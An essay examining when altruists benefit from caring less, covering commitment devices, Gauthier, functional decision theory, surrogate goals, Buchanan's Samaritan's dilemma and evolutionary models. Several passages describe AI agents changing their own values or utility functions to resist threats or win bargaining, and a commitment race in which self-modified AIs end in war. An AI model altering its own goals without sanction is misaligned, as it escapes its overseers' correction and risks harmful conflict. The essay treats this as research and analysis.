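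Altruists have an unusual problem with conditional offers, because people doubt that they will withhold help if the condition isn't met. Suppose the man tells his brother, "I'll clear your debts once you've held a job for six months, and not before." The brother believes the man will pay, because he knows the man wants to help him, but for the same reason he doubts the man will wait. So the man might put the money in a trust and instruct the trustee to release it only for medical bills or on proof of six months' work. He can then care about his brother as much as ever, because he can't release the money himself.

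An altruist can have a reason to be firm because its reputation affects others it cares about. Suppose a woman who runs a loan fund for poor farmers could do one of them 20 units of good by forgiving his debt. If other borrowers heard about it and stopped repaying, future borrowers would lose 50. She collects the debt because she cares about them too. *Devil's bargains and the real world* makes the similar point that someone who has staked their reputation on a threat may have a good reason to carry it out. But if this farmer is the fund's last borrower and nobody will hear what she did, she no longer has this reason to collect, and he may know that.

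An altruist can also let somebody else decide. Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) gives the classic argument for this. If a central bank cares a lot about employment, people expect it to let prices rise to create jobs. They demand higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Rogoff showed that society can do better by appointing a banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and nobody else has to change what they want. But the banker should not care only about inflation, because he would then do too little for employment when an unexpected shock hit.

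The man could likewise ask a stricter sister to manage the money he sets aside for their brother. If she is only a little stricter than he is, the brother may still persuade her to give in. If she is much stricter, she may refuse him money even when he is ill.

The strictest way to delegate retaliation is to use a machine. MacIntosh imagines a leader wearing an exoskeleton that he cannot take off and that will force his finger onto the retaliation button if an enemy attacks. Even people who think retaliation is irrational can accept that it might be rational to put the exoskeleton on. The leader does not choose the later movement of his finger, so only his decision to lock himself in has to be rational.

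MacIntosh then asks what the leader should do if the only way to commit himself is a pill that changes his desires. Judged by his current desires, the pill and the exoskeleton work equally well, so it is hard to see how he could accept one and refuse the other. But an altruist has a reason to prefer the exoskeleton. A leader who still hates what the machine is about to do will look for a way to stop it and want to help the survivors afterwards, while a leader who has taken the pill may do neither.

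### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Trustees and exoskeletons are costly and often unavailable. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person can sometimes do without them.

Suppose two relief agencies agree not to bid against each other for trucks. If both keep the agreement, each feeds 3 villages. If both break it, each feeds 2. If only one breaks it, that agency feeds 4 and the other feeds 1. Each director cares only about the villages in her own region, so she does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and feed 2 villages each, when they could have fed 3 each by keeping it.

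This is a prisoner's dilemma because the directors care about different people. If each gave the other region's villages a care weight of *a*, keeping the agreement with a partner who also kept it would be worth 3 + 3*a*, and breaking it would be worth 4 + *a*. Keeping it is better when *a* is above 0.5, whether or not the partner keeps it, so one solution is for the directors to care more about each other's villages.

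Gauthier's solution, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), leaves the directors' concerns as they are. He describes a "constrained maximiser", who keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. If the directors can recognise this disposition in each other, they will feed 3 villages each. To avoid being exploited, a constrained maximiser will break the agreement with a partner she expects to cheat.

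Gauthier needed to explain why it is rational to keep the agreement once the other side has done its part. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory was that an intention is rational if forming it best serves the agent's aims, and an act is rational if it was rational to intend it. The theory covered threats as well as promises, so it implied that a defender whose threat failed to deter an attack could rationally retaliate.

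By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. On his later theory, an agent should keep a commitment only if it will still be better off than if it had never made it. The director meets this condition because she feeds 3 villages instead of 2, but the defender does not, because retaliation adds a second disaster to the first.

Gauthier's later theory also rules out some useful promises. MacIntosh imagines a partner who will become 80% likely to cooperate first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. With the relief agencies' numbers, making that promise and always keeping it would feed 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 villages on average, compared with 2 without it. The theory still forbids the promise, because one time in five the director would have to keep her word to a partner who had already cheated, which would leave her worse off than if she had never given it.

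Lewis was replying to Gauthier when he judged forming an intention separately from fulfilling it. Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency, though he acknowledges in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that, sadly, an act that should be done may cause one that shouldn't.

If Lewis is right, commitments do not guarantee that an altruist will act rightly. A father may be right to resolve never to pay his daughter's debts, and then be wrong to refuse when she is about to lose her home. He still cares about her, but keeping his resolution hurts her as much as indifference would.

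It is also unclear whether a bare commitment is possible. Lewis observes in a footnote that you cannot give yourself an intention just by muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice. You would have to give yourself something that would move you to act, and that sounds like a new desire. If so, forming the intention already changes what you want. Lewis answers that acting on a desire that clashes with all your others is rational only in a minimal sense.

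MacIntosh goes further and argues that Gauthier's approach cannot work unless the agent's desires change. He calls the difficulty the reversion problem. Before the other director acts, the first director's desires favour being someone who keeps agreements, but once the other has kept her side, the same desires favour becoming someone who cheats. The other director can foresee this, so she won't trust the first.

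The reversion problem is serious for an agent that reconsiders everything at every moment. Most people do not live like that, and many already value keeping their word, so they do not need to edit themselves before making a promise. A director who did not value keeping her word might have to learn to, which would change her values without making her care less about her villages. MacIntosh's argument therefore weakens the claim that commitments can replace every self-edit, but it does not show that altruists need to care less about anyone.

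### Choosing as the best policy requires

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), try to solve this problem by changing how the agent chooses. Their agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would lead to the best results. It considers how other people's predictions of that procedure affect the results, as well as the effects of the act itself. It often follows the policy it would have wanted to be known for.

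In a standard example, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to town if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and he is good at reading faces. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing. If she would then refuse, he can see this and leaves her behind. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent pays, because the driver's prediction and her later choice both depend on the same decision procedure.

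Suppose the traveller is a doctor who would much rather spend the $1,000 on her patients. She can keep that preference and still pay for the ride. She also avoids the reversion problem, because after the ride she does not ask what would now be best.

For paying to be the better policy, the driver must predict whether she will pay with an accuracy that depends on how much the ride is worth to her. If he judges correctly with probability *p*, and the ride is worth *R* dollars to her, a policy of paying is worth *p*(*R* − 1,000) and a policy of not paying is worth (1 − *p*)*R*. Paying is better when *p* is greater than *R* / (2*R* − 1,000). He must be right more than 75% of the time if the ride is worth $1,500, but only slightly more than half the time if it is worth a million dollars because it saves her life.

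The example also specifies when the policy should have been chosen and with what information, but real life leaves both open. There are countless policies that the doctor might once have wanted to be known for, in situations she has never been in, and she can't be bound by all of them. If a policy of retaliation was the best one to be known for and it fails to deter an attack, this way of choosing may also require her to retaliate. Lewis's reply to Gauthier applies here too, because the policy's merits don't help the people she would kill.

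Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a similar restriction. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, even if Claude is confident that doing so would be good and is right. Anthropic's reason is that people don't have the same evidence as Claude, and it wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. Anthropic admits that this restraint may have bad effects, but it does not ask Claude to care less about the people who would suffer them. Elsewhere, it asks Claude to care about everyone its actions affect.

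### Giving a threat something harmless to aim at

An altruist's concern gives other people something to threaten. Someone who wants money from a devoted father can threaten his daughter. The obvious defence is to refuse all such demands, but if someone threatens her anyway, the daughter suffers for his refusal.

Another defence is for the altruist to add a surrogate goal, one that does not matter in itself, in the hope that people will threaten that goal instead of what the altruist cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it the following year. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the added goal to a "honeypot", a decoy that computer security experts set up to attract attackers.

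*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he would about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

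Suppose Bob is an altruist who runs a chain of cheap pharmacies for his patients' sake. If he closes the local branch, his patients lose 40 units. If Alice runs the advertisements, some of them stop taking their medicine and they lose 100. The closure is worth $60 to Alice, and she always carries out her threat if the agent refuses.

| Alice's threat | Chance that the agent gives in | Alice's expected gain | Patients' expected loss |
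|---|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | 70% | $12 | 58 |
| Burn the money; the agent cares equally | 70% | $12 | 28 |
| Burn the money; the agent cares too little | 10% | −$84 | 4 |
| Burn the money; the agent cares too much | 90% | $44 | 36 |

The surrogate goal cuts the patients' expected loss from 58 to 28, and Alice does exactly as well as before. Alice would never make the threat in the third row, although that row looks even better for the patients. She would go back to the advertisements, and the expected loss would be 58 again. In the last row, threats have become so profitable that she will probably make more of them.

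Bob could instead have an agent that cared less about his patients, or one under strict orders to refuse. Suppose this tougher agent gave in to the advertisement threat only 10% of the time. Alice would expect to lose $84 by making the threat, so if she understood this she wouldn't make it, and the patients would lose nothing. If she made the threat anyway, they would lose 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 94. The tougher agent is therefore better than the surrogate goal only if the chance that she threatens anyway is below about 30%. Even then, Bob can make his agent tougher with strict orders and still care about his patients as much as ever.

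### What surrogate goals require

Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, and she needs a reason to choose that threat over the advertisements. If the agent cares equally about both, she is indifferent and may still choose the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, the agent will then refuse more of the threats that do real harm.

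Making the two threats equally attractive is also hard when each side knows things the other does not. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this as one of two main obstacles. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows what she would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance in reputation. Alice may know that nobody would trace the advertisements to her, but that her shareholders would be furious if she burned money. She will then stick to the advertisements even if the agent cares equally about both.

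Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios in which a model had to give in to a threat or refuse. Simply telling the model to treat burned money as a real harm worked poorly. Training the model further on suitable answers worked much better, as did dividing the task into three separate steps: detecting a surrogate threat, translating it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and responding to the translation without any mention of surrogate goals.

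They also used 1,216 further scenarios to check whether the models had started to protect money from burning when nobody was making a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and the extra training changed it by about 9. An altruist that adopts a surrogate goal itself faces this danger, because it might spend time rescuing banknotes when it could have been helping people.

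The results are encouraging but limited. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. More importantly, the experiments measured how models responded to threats, not whether a real Alice would believe the surrogate goal was real and change her threat accordingly.

### Safer versions of the same game

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study people who send representatives to play for them. The people can agree to limit what their representatives may do and to have them value the outcomes differently than the people themselves do. In the paper's opening example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and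 both fear a war over it. They might tell their negotiators to leave the armies at home but to bargain as if conflicting demands would still lead to war.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyzes a version of the game of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and if both dare, they crash. The second player can also concede, but this is always worse for that player than swerving, so we can assume it never happens. Before playing, the two agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper and to let the slips decide what they actually do. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

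| What the players choose | Original game | Game with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps each player's incentives the same, so they should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. But no outcome is worse for anyone, and most are better. If both write "dare", for example, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, which gives each −2 on average. If only the first player writes "dare", the second really concedes, which gives the first 8 and the second 0. The first then pays the second 3.

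The players don't have to agree about who would have won the original game. This helps because each may expect the other to swerve, and then neither will accept an even split. The method assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse for them, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption fails if a player would swerve to avoid a real crash but is bolder when only a slip of paper is at stake.

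The players also have to keep their agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers promises that others can check afterwards by observing the game, such as a promise not to use certain weapons. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead considers computer programs that play on people's behalf. If the programs would have reached a wasteful outcome, they "renegotiate" and replace it with one better for both sides.

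In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Safe improvements were more common, and larger, when the players could pay each other depending on what they had written. But payments also tended to give the players more to disagree about, because they allow many possible improvements and each player prefers a different one. So a method for avoiding one bargaining failure can create another, smaller one.

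### Where the substitutes fail

A commitment not to help has to be stronger than the altruist's desire to help. If the man's brother is about to lose his home, and preventing this is worth $2,000 to the man, a $500 fine for helping will not stop him, and his brother can work this out too. The more an altruist cares, the larger the penalty it needs, and a penalty large enough to stop the man from helping on an ordinary day may also stop him when his brother really needs help. A man who cared a little less could use a smaller penalty and still break the commitment in an emergency.

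Sometimes the parties have no way to make a credible commitment, for example when they have no court, no trustee they both accept and no future dealings, and neither can read the other's face. Commitments can also make a conflict worse. CLR's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that agents that can inspect each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more attractive, because inspection makes those commitments more credible. If two sides each bind themselves to accept no less than 60% of a sum before either learns what the other has done, neither can back down and both get nothing.

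Other cases depend on the attitude itself. MacIntosh's donor will give the gift only if the recipient stops wanting it, so no promise about conduct will satisfy him. If a wife wants to matter more to her husband than strangers do, he can't give her that by signing a contract to spend Sundays at home.

Commitments also do little for an altruist whose problem is exhaustion. The hospice nurse who grieves over every patient is not bargaining with anyone, and nobody doubts her word. If she agreed with her manager never to work more than four days a week, she would probably last longer in the job, but she would still take her grief home on each of those four days.

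## Whether caring less wins better terms from others

When no contract, trustee or reputation can hold an altruist to a refusal, caring less may be the only way to make the refusal believable. Whether the altruist then gets better terms depends on how the other person responds. Some people take more from an altruist the more it cares about them, so they will take less if it cares less. Others cooperate because the altruist cares, and they stop when it doesn't.

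### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described the first kind of response in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". His Samaritan wants to help a person in need who could do more to support himself. Sescon reproduces Buchanan's rankings in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, with 4 for the outcome a player likes best and 1 for the one they like least. The Samaritan gets 4 if she helps and the recipient works, and 3 if she helps and he idles. If she refuses, she gets 2 if he works and 1 if he idles, so she helps whatever he does. When she helps, he gets 3 from working and 4 from idling, so he idles.

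To see what caring less would be worth, we need to know how much the altruist values each outcome, not just how it ranks them. Suppose the recipient first decides whether to work, and the altruist then decides whether to help. The table shows each player's payoffs and how much the altruist values each outcome at three care weights.

| Outcome | Altruist's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.8 | Value at 1 |
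|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no help | 10 | 6 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 16 |
| Works, help | 8 | 9 | 11.6 | 15.2 | 17 |
| Idles, no help | 10 | 1 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 11 |
| Idles, help | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

With a care weight of 0.8, the altruist always helps. The recipient gets 9 if he works and 10 if he idles, so he idles, and the altruist values that outcome at 14. If the altruist cuts its weight to 0.4 and the recipient knows this, he expects no help either way. He then gets 6 from working and 1 from idling, so he works. By its original weight, the altruist values this outcome at 14.8, up from 14.

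A smaller cut would achieve nothing. The altruist helps a worker if its weight is above 2/3, but it helps an idler if its weight is above 4/9, because the idler needs help more. At a weight of 0.5, it would therefore help the recipient only if he idled, which gives him an even stronger reason to idle. This resembles Buchanan's "passive" version of the dilemma, in which the Samaritan would not help a man who works, but her conscience would not let her refuse help to somebody in dire need.

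The altruist would do even better by helping the recipient only if he works. The recipient would then choose between a payoff of 9 from working and 1 from idling, so he would work, and the altruist would value the outcome at 15.2. But no care weight produces this behaviour, because an altruist that cares enough to help the worker also cares enough to help the idler. The altruist needs a new decision rule and must stick to it when the recipient tests it.

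According to an article in ProMarket, Buchanan thought a Samaritan should refuse to help until the recipient makes an effort, and bear the pain of watching him go without. He called the quality this takes strategic courage, and thought most people had become too "soft" for it. The pain is greater for those who care more. In the table, the altruist loses 3.2 by refusing an idler at a weight of 0.8, and 5 at a weight of 1. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* similarly finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage.

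### Who gains from the cut

When the altruist cares less, the recipient's payoff falls from 10, when he idles with help, to 6, when he works without it. The altruist's own payoff rises from 6 to 10, so caring less only moves 4 units from the recipient to the altruist. Judged by its original weight *a* on the recipient's payoff, the altruist gains 4 − 4*a*. That is 2 for an altruist with a weight of 0.5 and nothing for one with a weight of 1, who cares about the recipient's 4 units as much as its own.

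So an altruist can't claim that caring less is good for the recipient unless the recipient gets some benefit that the table leaves out. For example, a year of work might teach him a trade that is worth 5 units to him later. He would then be better off overall, and even an altruist with a weight of 1 would have a reason to make the cut. Economists often use Buchanan's phrase for cases in which help makes people less self-reliant and eventually poorer, although the *ProMarket* article acknowledges that the evidence for such effects is not always clear.

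The altruist could also give the 4 units it saves to somebody who needs them more. But it will do so only if it still cares about that person, which is a reason to lower its weight for the recipient alone.

Buchanan's Samaritan is not quite an altruist. In the *ProMarket* account, she gets no satisfaction from the recipient's higher income, and she helps in order to change how he behaves. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* argues that altruism alone doesn't explain the dilemma, which also requires the Samaritan to dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. In the table, helping leaves the altruist with 8 if the recipient works but only 6 if he idles. If it were left with 8 in both cases, an altruist with a weight of 0.8 would value helping the idler at 16, more than any other outcome. It would then have no dilemma, like a mother who is happy to support her grown son while he paints.

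An altruist can also change what it gives. Sescon describes a farmer who works four hours a day on a small plot and still can't feed his family properly. If a donor gives him just enough food to cover the shortfall, he keeps working four hours. If the donor gives him more food, he might cut back to two. But if he has spare land and the donor gives him a small tractor and some training, he might work eight. Sescon concludes that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's effort, not when it makes that effort more productive.

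In Sescon's data on Philippine households, gifts and remittances were generally associated with shorter working hours, but with longer hours among the people who worked the most. Cause and effect are hard to tell apart here, because relatives also send money to people who have lost their jobs. Still, a donor who suspects that food parcels are keeping a farmer from working has good reason to try giving him a tractor instead before trying to care less about him.

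### Paying a ransom

Threats make a stronger case for caring less, because the person the altruist cares about can gain from the change. Suppose a gang can spend 1 to seize the altruist's friend and then demand a ransom of 5. If the altruist doesn't pay, the gang will do her 20 units of harm. An altruist with a care weight of 1 pays, since losing 5 is better than letting her suffer 20, and the gang profits by 4.

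At a weight of 0.2, the harm to the friend counts for only 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the altruist would refuse to pay 5. A gang that knows this expects to lose 1 by seizing her, so it leaves her alone. The altruist saves the ransom, which makes it better off by 5 by its original standard. Cutting a weight of 1 gained nothing in the Samaritan's dilemma because the altruist's gain came at the expense of the person it was trying to help, whereas here it comes at the expense of the gang.

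The gang might not notice the change. It then seizes the friend, the altruist refuses to pay, and the friend suffers the 20 units of harm. If the chance of this is *q*, the expected loss is 20*q*, compared with a certain loss of 5 if the altruist keeps its weight at 1 and pays. The self-edit is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is below 1/4.

This calculation gives no weight to the gang's profits. An altruist who counted them as much as its own money would see the ransom as a transfer, so the only loss from paying it would be the 1 unit the gang spent on the seizure. The self-edit would then risk 21 units to save 1, and would be worthwhile only if *q* were below 1/21. An altruist that cares more widely therefore has to be surer that the gang will notice.

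Repeated threats favour the edit. If the gang would come back every year for five years, paying would cost 25 in total. If it would give up for good after one refusal, the loss from refusing would be at most 20, even if the gang was certain to fail to notice the edit the first time. But the friend would bear all of that loss, so she may reasonably prefer that the altruist pay.

A lower care weight also affects everything else the altruist does for her. With a weight of 1, the altruist would give up 4 units to bring her 8. With a weight of 0.2 it would refuse, and each refusal is a net loss of 4 by its original standard, so two refusals outweigh the ransom it saved.

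Changing only how the altruist responds to threats would sacrifice less than weakening its care. Miller and colleagues suggest that an artificial intelligence could make itself a poor target by publicly giving itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers. But they acknowledge that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is also withholding something until she gets money. If the aversion is too broad, it will interfere with ordinary trade, and if it is too narrow, a clever blackmailer will find a threat it doesn't cover.

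Lowering the care weight is particularly useless against Pascal's mugging, in which the threat is enormous and very unlikely to be real. Suppose a stranger demands 5 units and claims that he will otherwise do 20 units of harm to each of 10¹⁴ people. If the chance that he can do this is one in 10¹², the expected harm is 2,000 units. An altruist with a weight of 1 would comply, while one with a weight of 0.001 would count the harm as 2 and refuse. But the stranger can respond by threatening more people. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might change its utility function so that it never gives in to such threats. This is more promising than caring a little less about everyone.

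### When caring less makes people behave worse

In the cases so far, the other person has taken advantage of the altruist's care, but Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem describes families in which care has the opposite effect. Becker proposed and named the theorem in 1974 (Bergstrom 2005, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*). According to the theorem, if the head of a family cares about all the other members and gives them money, even the selfish ones will do whatever maximizes the family's total income.

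Suppose a mother has an income of 100 and her selfish son has 20. She wants him to have 40% of their combined income, so she gives him 28, which brings him to 48. He then thinks of a scheme that would bring him 10 but cost her 30. Their combined income would fall from 120 to 100, and she would top him up to only 40. That would leave him 8 worse off, so he drops the scheme. For the same reason, he would give up 10 to bring her 30, since 40% of 140 is 56.

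If the mother cared less, she might want him to have only 20% of the total. She would give him 4, and he would have 24. The same scheme would now leave him with 30, which is more than 20% of the new total, so she would give him nothing. He would still go ahead, because he would have 6 more than without the scheme. She would end up with 70 and he would have 30. Her caring less would therefore make them both poorer, since they had 72 and 48 when she cared more.

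Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, uses examples to show that the theorem fails unless utility is transferable, which roughly means that the family can shift welfare between members as easily as it shifts money. In the Samaritan's dilemma, for example, the payoffs add up to 17 when the recipient works and gets help, and to 16 when he idles and gets help, but he idles because he enjoys the free time. The altruist can only help or refuse, so it can't adjust the help to make him share in the loss.

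Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, observes that the two ideas imply conflicting strategies for altruists. The mother should decide on her gift after seeing what her son does. If she handed over the 28 first, he would carry out his scheme and keep 58. In the first game, by contrast, an altruist with a weight of 0.8 should decide before the recipient does. If the altruist could irrevocably refuse help, the recipient would work, and the altruist would get the same 14.8 without caring any less.

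More care also helps when two people would each gain by harming the other. CORE Econ's *Social preferences* describes two farmers, Anil and Bala, who can each spray a toxic pesticide or use a gentler method of pest control. Their payoffs match those of the two relief agencies that bid for trucks. Each farmer gets 3 if neither sprays and 2 if both do, while a lone sprayer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Two selfish farmers will both spray, but two with care weights above 0.5 will not. If two farmers with weights of 0.8 both cut them to 0.4, they will both start spraying and each will lose one unit every season.

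But if Bala is selfish and only Anil cares, Anil may do better to care less. Suppose they farm next to each other for many years and Bala values each season at 90% of the one before. If Anil is selfish too, he can threaten to spray every season after Bala first sprays. Spraying would then earn Bala 4 in the first season and 2 in each later one, for a discounted total of 22, while cooperating would earn him 30, so he cooperates. If Anil's weight is 0.8, Bala knows that Anil will never spray, so Bala can spray every season for a discounted total of 40. Anil then values each season's outcome at 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. If he had been selfish, the outcome would have been worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 by that same weight.

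Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists in families have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal. They also argue that being open to exploitation can lead family members to do things that leave everyone worse off. For example, a father might put his savings into a house he doesn't need so that his son can't ask for the money. Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, notes that economists had several models in which altruism is socially counterproductive.

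Anil doesn't necessarily have to become selfish, though. He needs to be able to punish Bala, and he could do that while still caring about him if he could bring himself to follow a rule that required it. Bernheim and Stark's argument is therefore a better reason to learn to punish than to stop caring, except for people who will never learn to punish unless they stop caring.

### How the other person responds

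Economists who study the evolution of preferences have looked for a more general answer. In their models, people act on their preferences, including any concern for others, but how many offspring they have depends only on their own material payoff. Helmut Bester and Werner Güth found in *Is Altruism Evolutionarily Stable?* (1998) that selection can favour either altruism or self-interest, depending on whether one person doing more makes the other want to do more or less.

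An example of each shows why. Two shopkeepers on the same street choose how much to advertise, and each one's advertising brings customers to both. If one chooses *x* and the other chooses *y*, the first earns *x*(4 + *y* − *x*). Two fishermen choose how much to catch, and each one's catch lowers the price that both receive, so the first earns *x*(12 − *y* − *x*). In both cases, two selfish people each choose 4 and earn 16. The table shows what happens if one of them has a care weight of 0.5 and the other, who is selfish, knows this.

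| Situation | Altruist chooses | Other chooses | Altruist earns | Other earns | Value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops, both selfish | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Shops, one altruist | 5.6 | 4.8 | 17.92 | 23.04 | 29.44 |
| Fishing, both selfish | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Fishing, one altruist | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 23.04 | 23.04 |

The caring shopkeeper advertises more to help the other shopkeeper. This makes advertising more worthwhile for the other, who also does more of it, and the altruist ends up richer than if it had been selfish. The caring fisherman catches less, but the other fisherman responds by catching more. Even when the other's payoff is counted at the altruist's own weight of 0.5, the result is slightly worse than if the altruist had not cared at all, so it has a reason to care less.

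As in the Samaritan's dilemma, this reason disappears for someone who cares enough. A fisherman with a weight of 1 would stay at home and let the other catch 6. He would earn nothing and the other would earn 36, which is more than the 32 that two selfish fishermen earn together. He would not regret being poor, because he values the other's earnings as much as his own.

In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed that in almost every game, people can increase their own material payoff by having preferences that differ somewhat from their material interest, because of how others respond. But the useful preference may be spite. A fisherman who gives the other's earnings a weight of −1/3 would catch 4.8, drive the other down to 3.6 and earn 17.28. Natural selection might favor him for this, but the altruist with a weight of 0.5 would value the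 outcome at 23.76, which is less than the 24 it would get by not caring. An altruist should therefore be careful about copying whatever succeeds in these models, because they count only a person's own material payoff as success.

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) let care weights evolve in a simulated population. They found that a population of selfish individuals does not last, because altruists who can recognise each other invade it. In their version of the farmers' problem, a lone defector earned 5, so the usual theory predicts that nobody will cooperate if mutual cooperation earns less than that. In the simulations, cooperation evolved once mutual cooperation earned more than 4.

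In their explanation, moderate care makes a person's cooperation depend on what the other person does. Suppose two people earn 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, while someone who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Someone who gives the other's earnings less than 1/4 the weight of their own always defects, and someone who gives them more than 2/3 the weight always cooperates. Someone in between is willing to cooperate with a cooperator but will defect against a defector. With a weight of 0.5, for instance, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 3.

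An altruist that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.8 gives the partner no reason to care in return, because a selfish partner earns 5 and a caring one earns 4. If the altruist cuts its weight to 0.5, a selfish partner earns only 2, while a partner who cares at least a little can still earn 4, as long as each expects the other to cooperate. Judged by the altruist's original weight, the outcome with a selfish partner was worth 4 before the cut. If the cut leads that partner to start caring, the outcome is worth 7.2. If the partner stays selfish, it is worth 3.6, a small loss.

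In this game, an altruist can care too much, but it must not stop caring. Salahshour and Couzin get conditional cooperation this way without building it in as a rule. The main weakness of their model is the assumption that everyone knows exactly how altruistic everyone else is. They suggest this could be realistic in small groups or where people have reputations.

Parents and public officials rarely deal with just one kind of person. A welfare office that becomes stricter with people who could work will also be stricter with some who can't. If nine recipients out of ten are too ill to work, refusing them help in the first game leaves each of them 9 units worse off and the altruist 4 units better off. An altruist who gives the recipients' welfare a weight of 0.8 then loses 3.2 on each of the nine to gain 0.8 on the tenth.

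### When both sides harden

A negotiator who considers caring less should expect the other side to consider it too. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one has changed its values so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. But if both have made this change, no split satisfies both, and they get nothing.

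The change is less tempting the more likely the other side is to make it too. Suppose that two unchanged agents would split the money equally, and that the other side hardens with probability *r*. Hardening brings 80(1 − *r*) dollars on average and staying soft brings 50(1 − *r*) + 20*r*, so hardening is better whenever *r* is below 0.6. If each side cares only about its own money and hardens 60% of the time, neither can do better by changing its plans alone, and talks collapse in 36% of cases. Each gets $32 on average, compared with $50 if neither had been able to harden.

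Caring about the other side makes this much less likely. If both have a care weight of 0.5, hardening is worthwhile only when *r* is below 0.2, so talks collapse in only 4% of cases and each gets $48 on average. With a weight of 1, neither has any reason to harden. But the concern has to be for the other side. Someone who bargains on behalf of refugees may care intensely about the refugees and not at all about the shipping company, which makes her more willing to harden.

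Competition among many agents could push this much further. Miller and colleagues compare it to a starving city whose people ask Lord Voldemort for help. He promises to end hunger permanently for the 70% who have injured themselves the most. Everyone then has a reason to injure themselves slightly more than their neighbours, until the winners are barely better off than the dead. Similarly, artificial agents struggling to survive might each give up a little more of their original goals to become better allies or more frightening enemies, and end up with almost none of them. They could agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to exceed it.

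It also matters who hardens first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who look only at the consequences of their choices and ignore how the situation came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in when someone else has made a credible threat first. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw theirs out at the same moment, they crash.

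The race also gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that change themselves early on so that they will resist and severely punish bullies. Their intent is the same, but they use slightly different formulas to decide which demands are fair. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight an all-out war.

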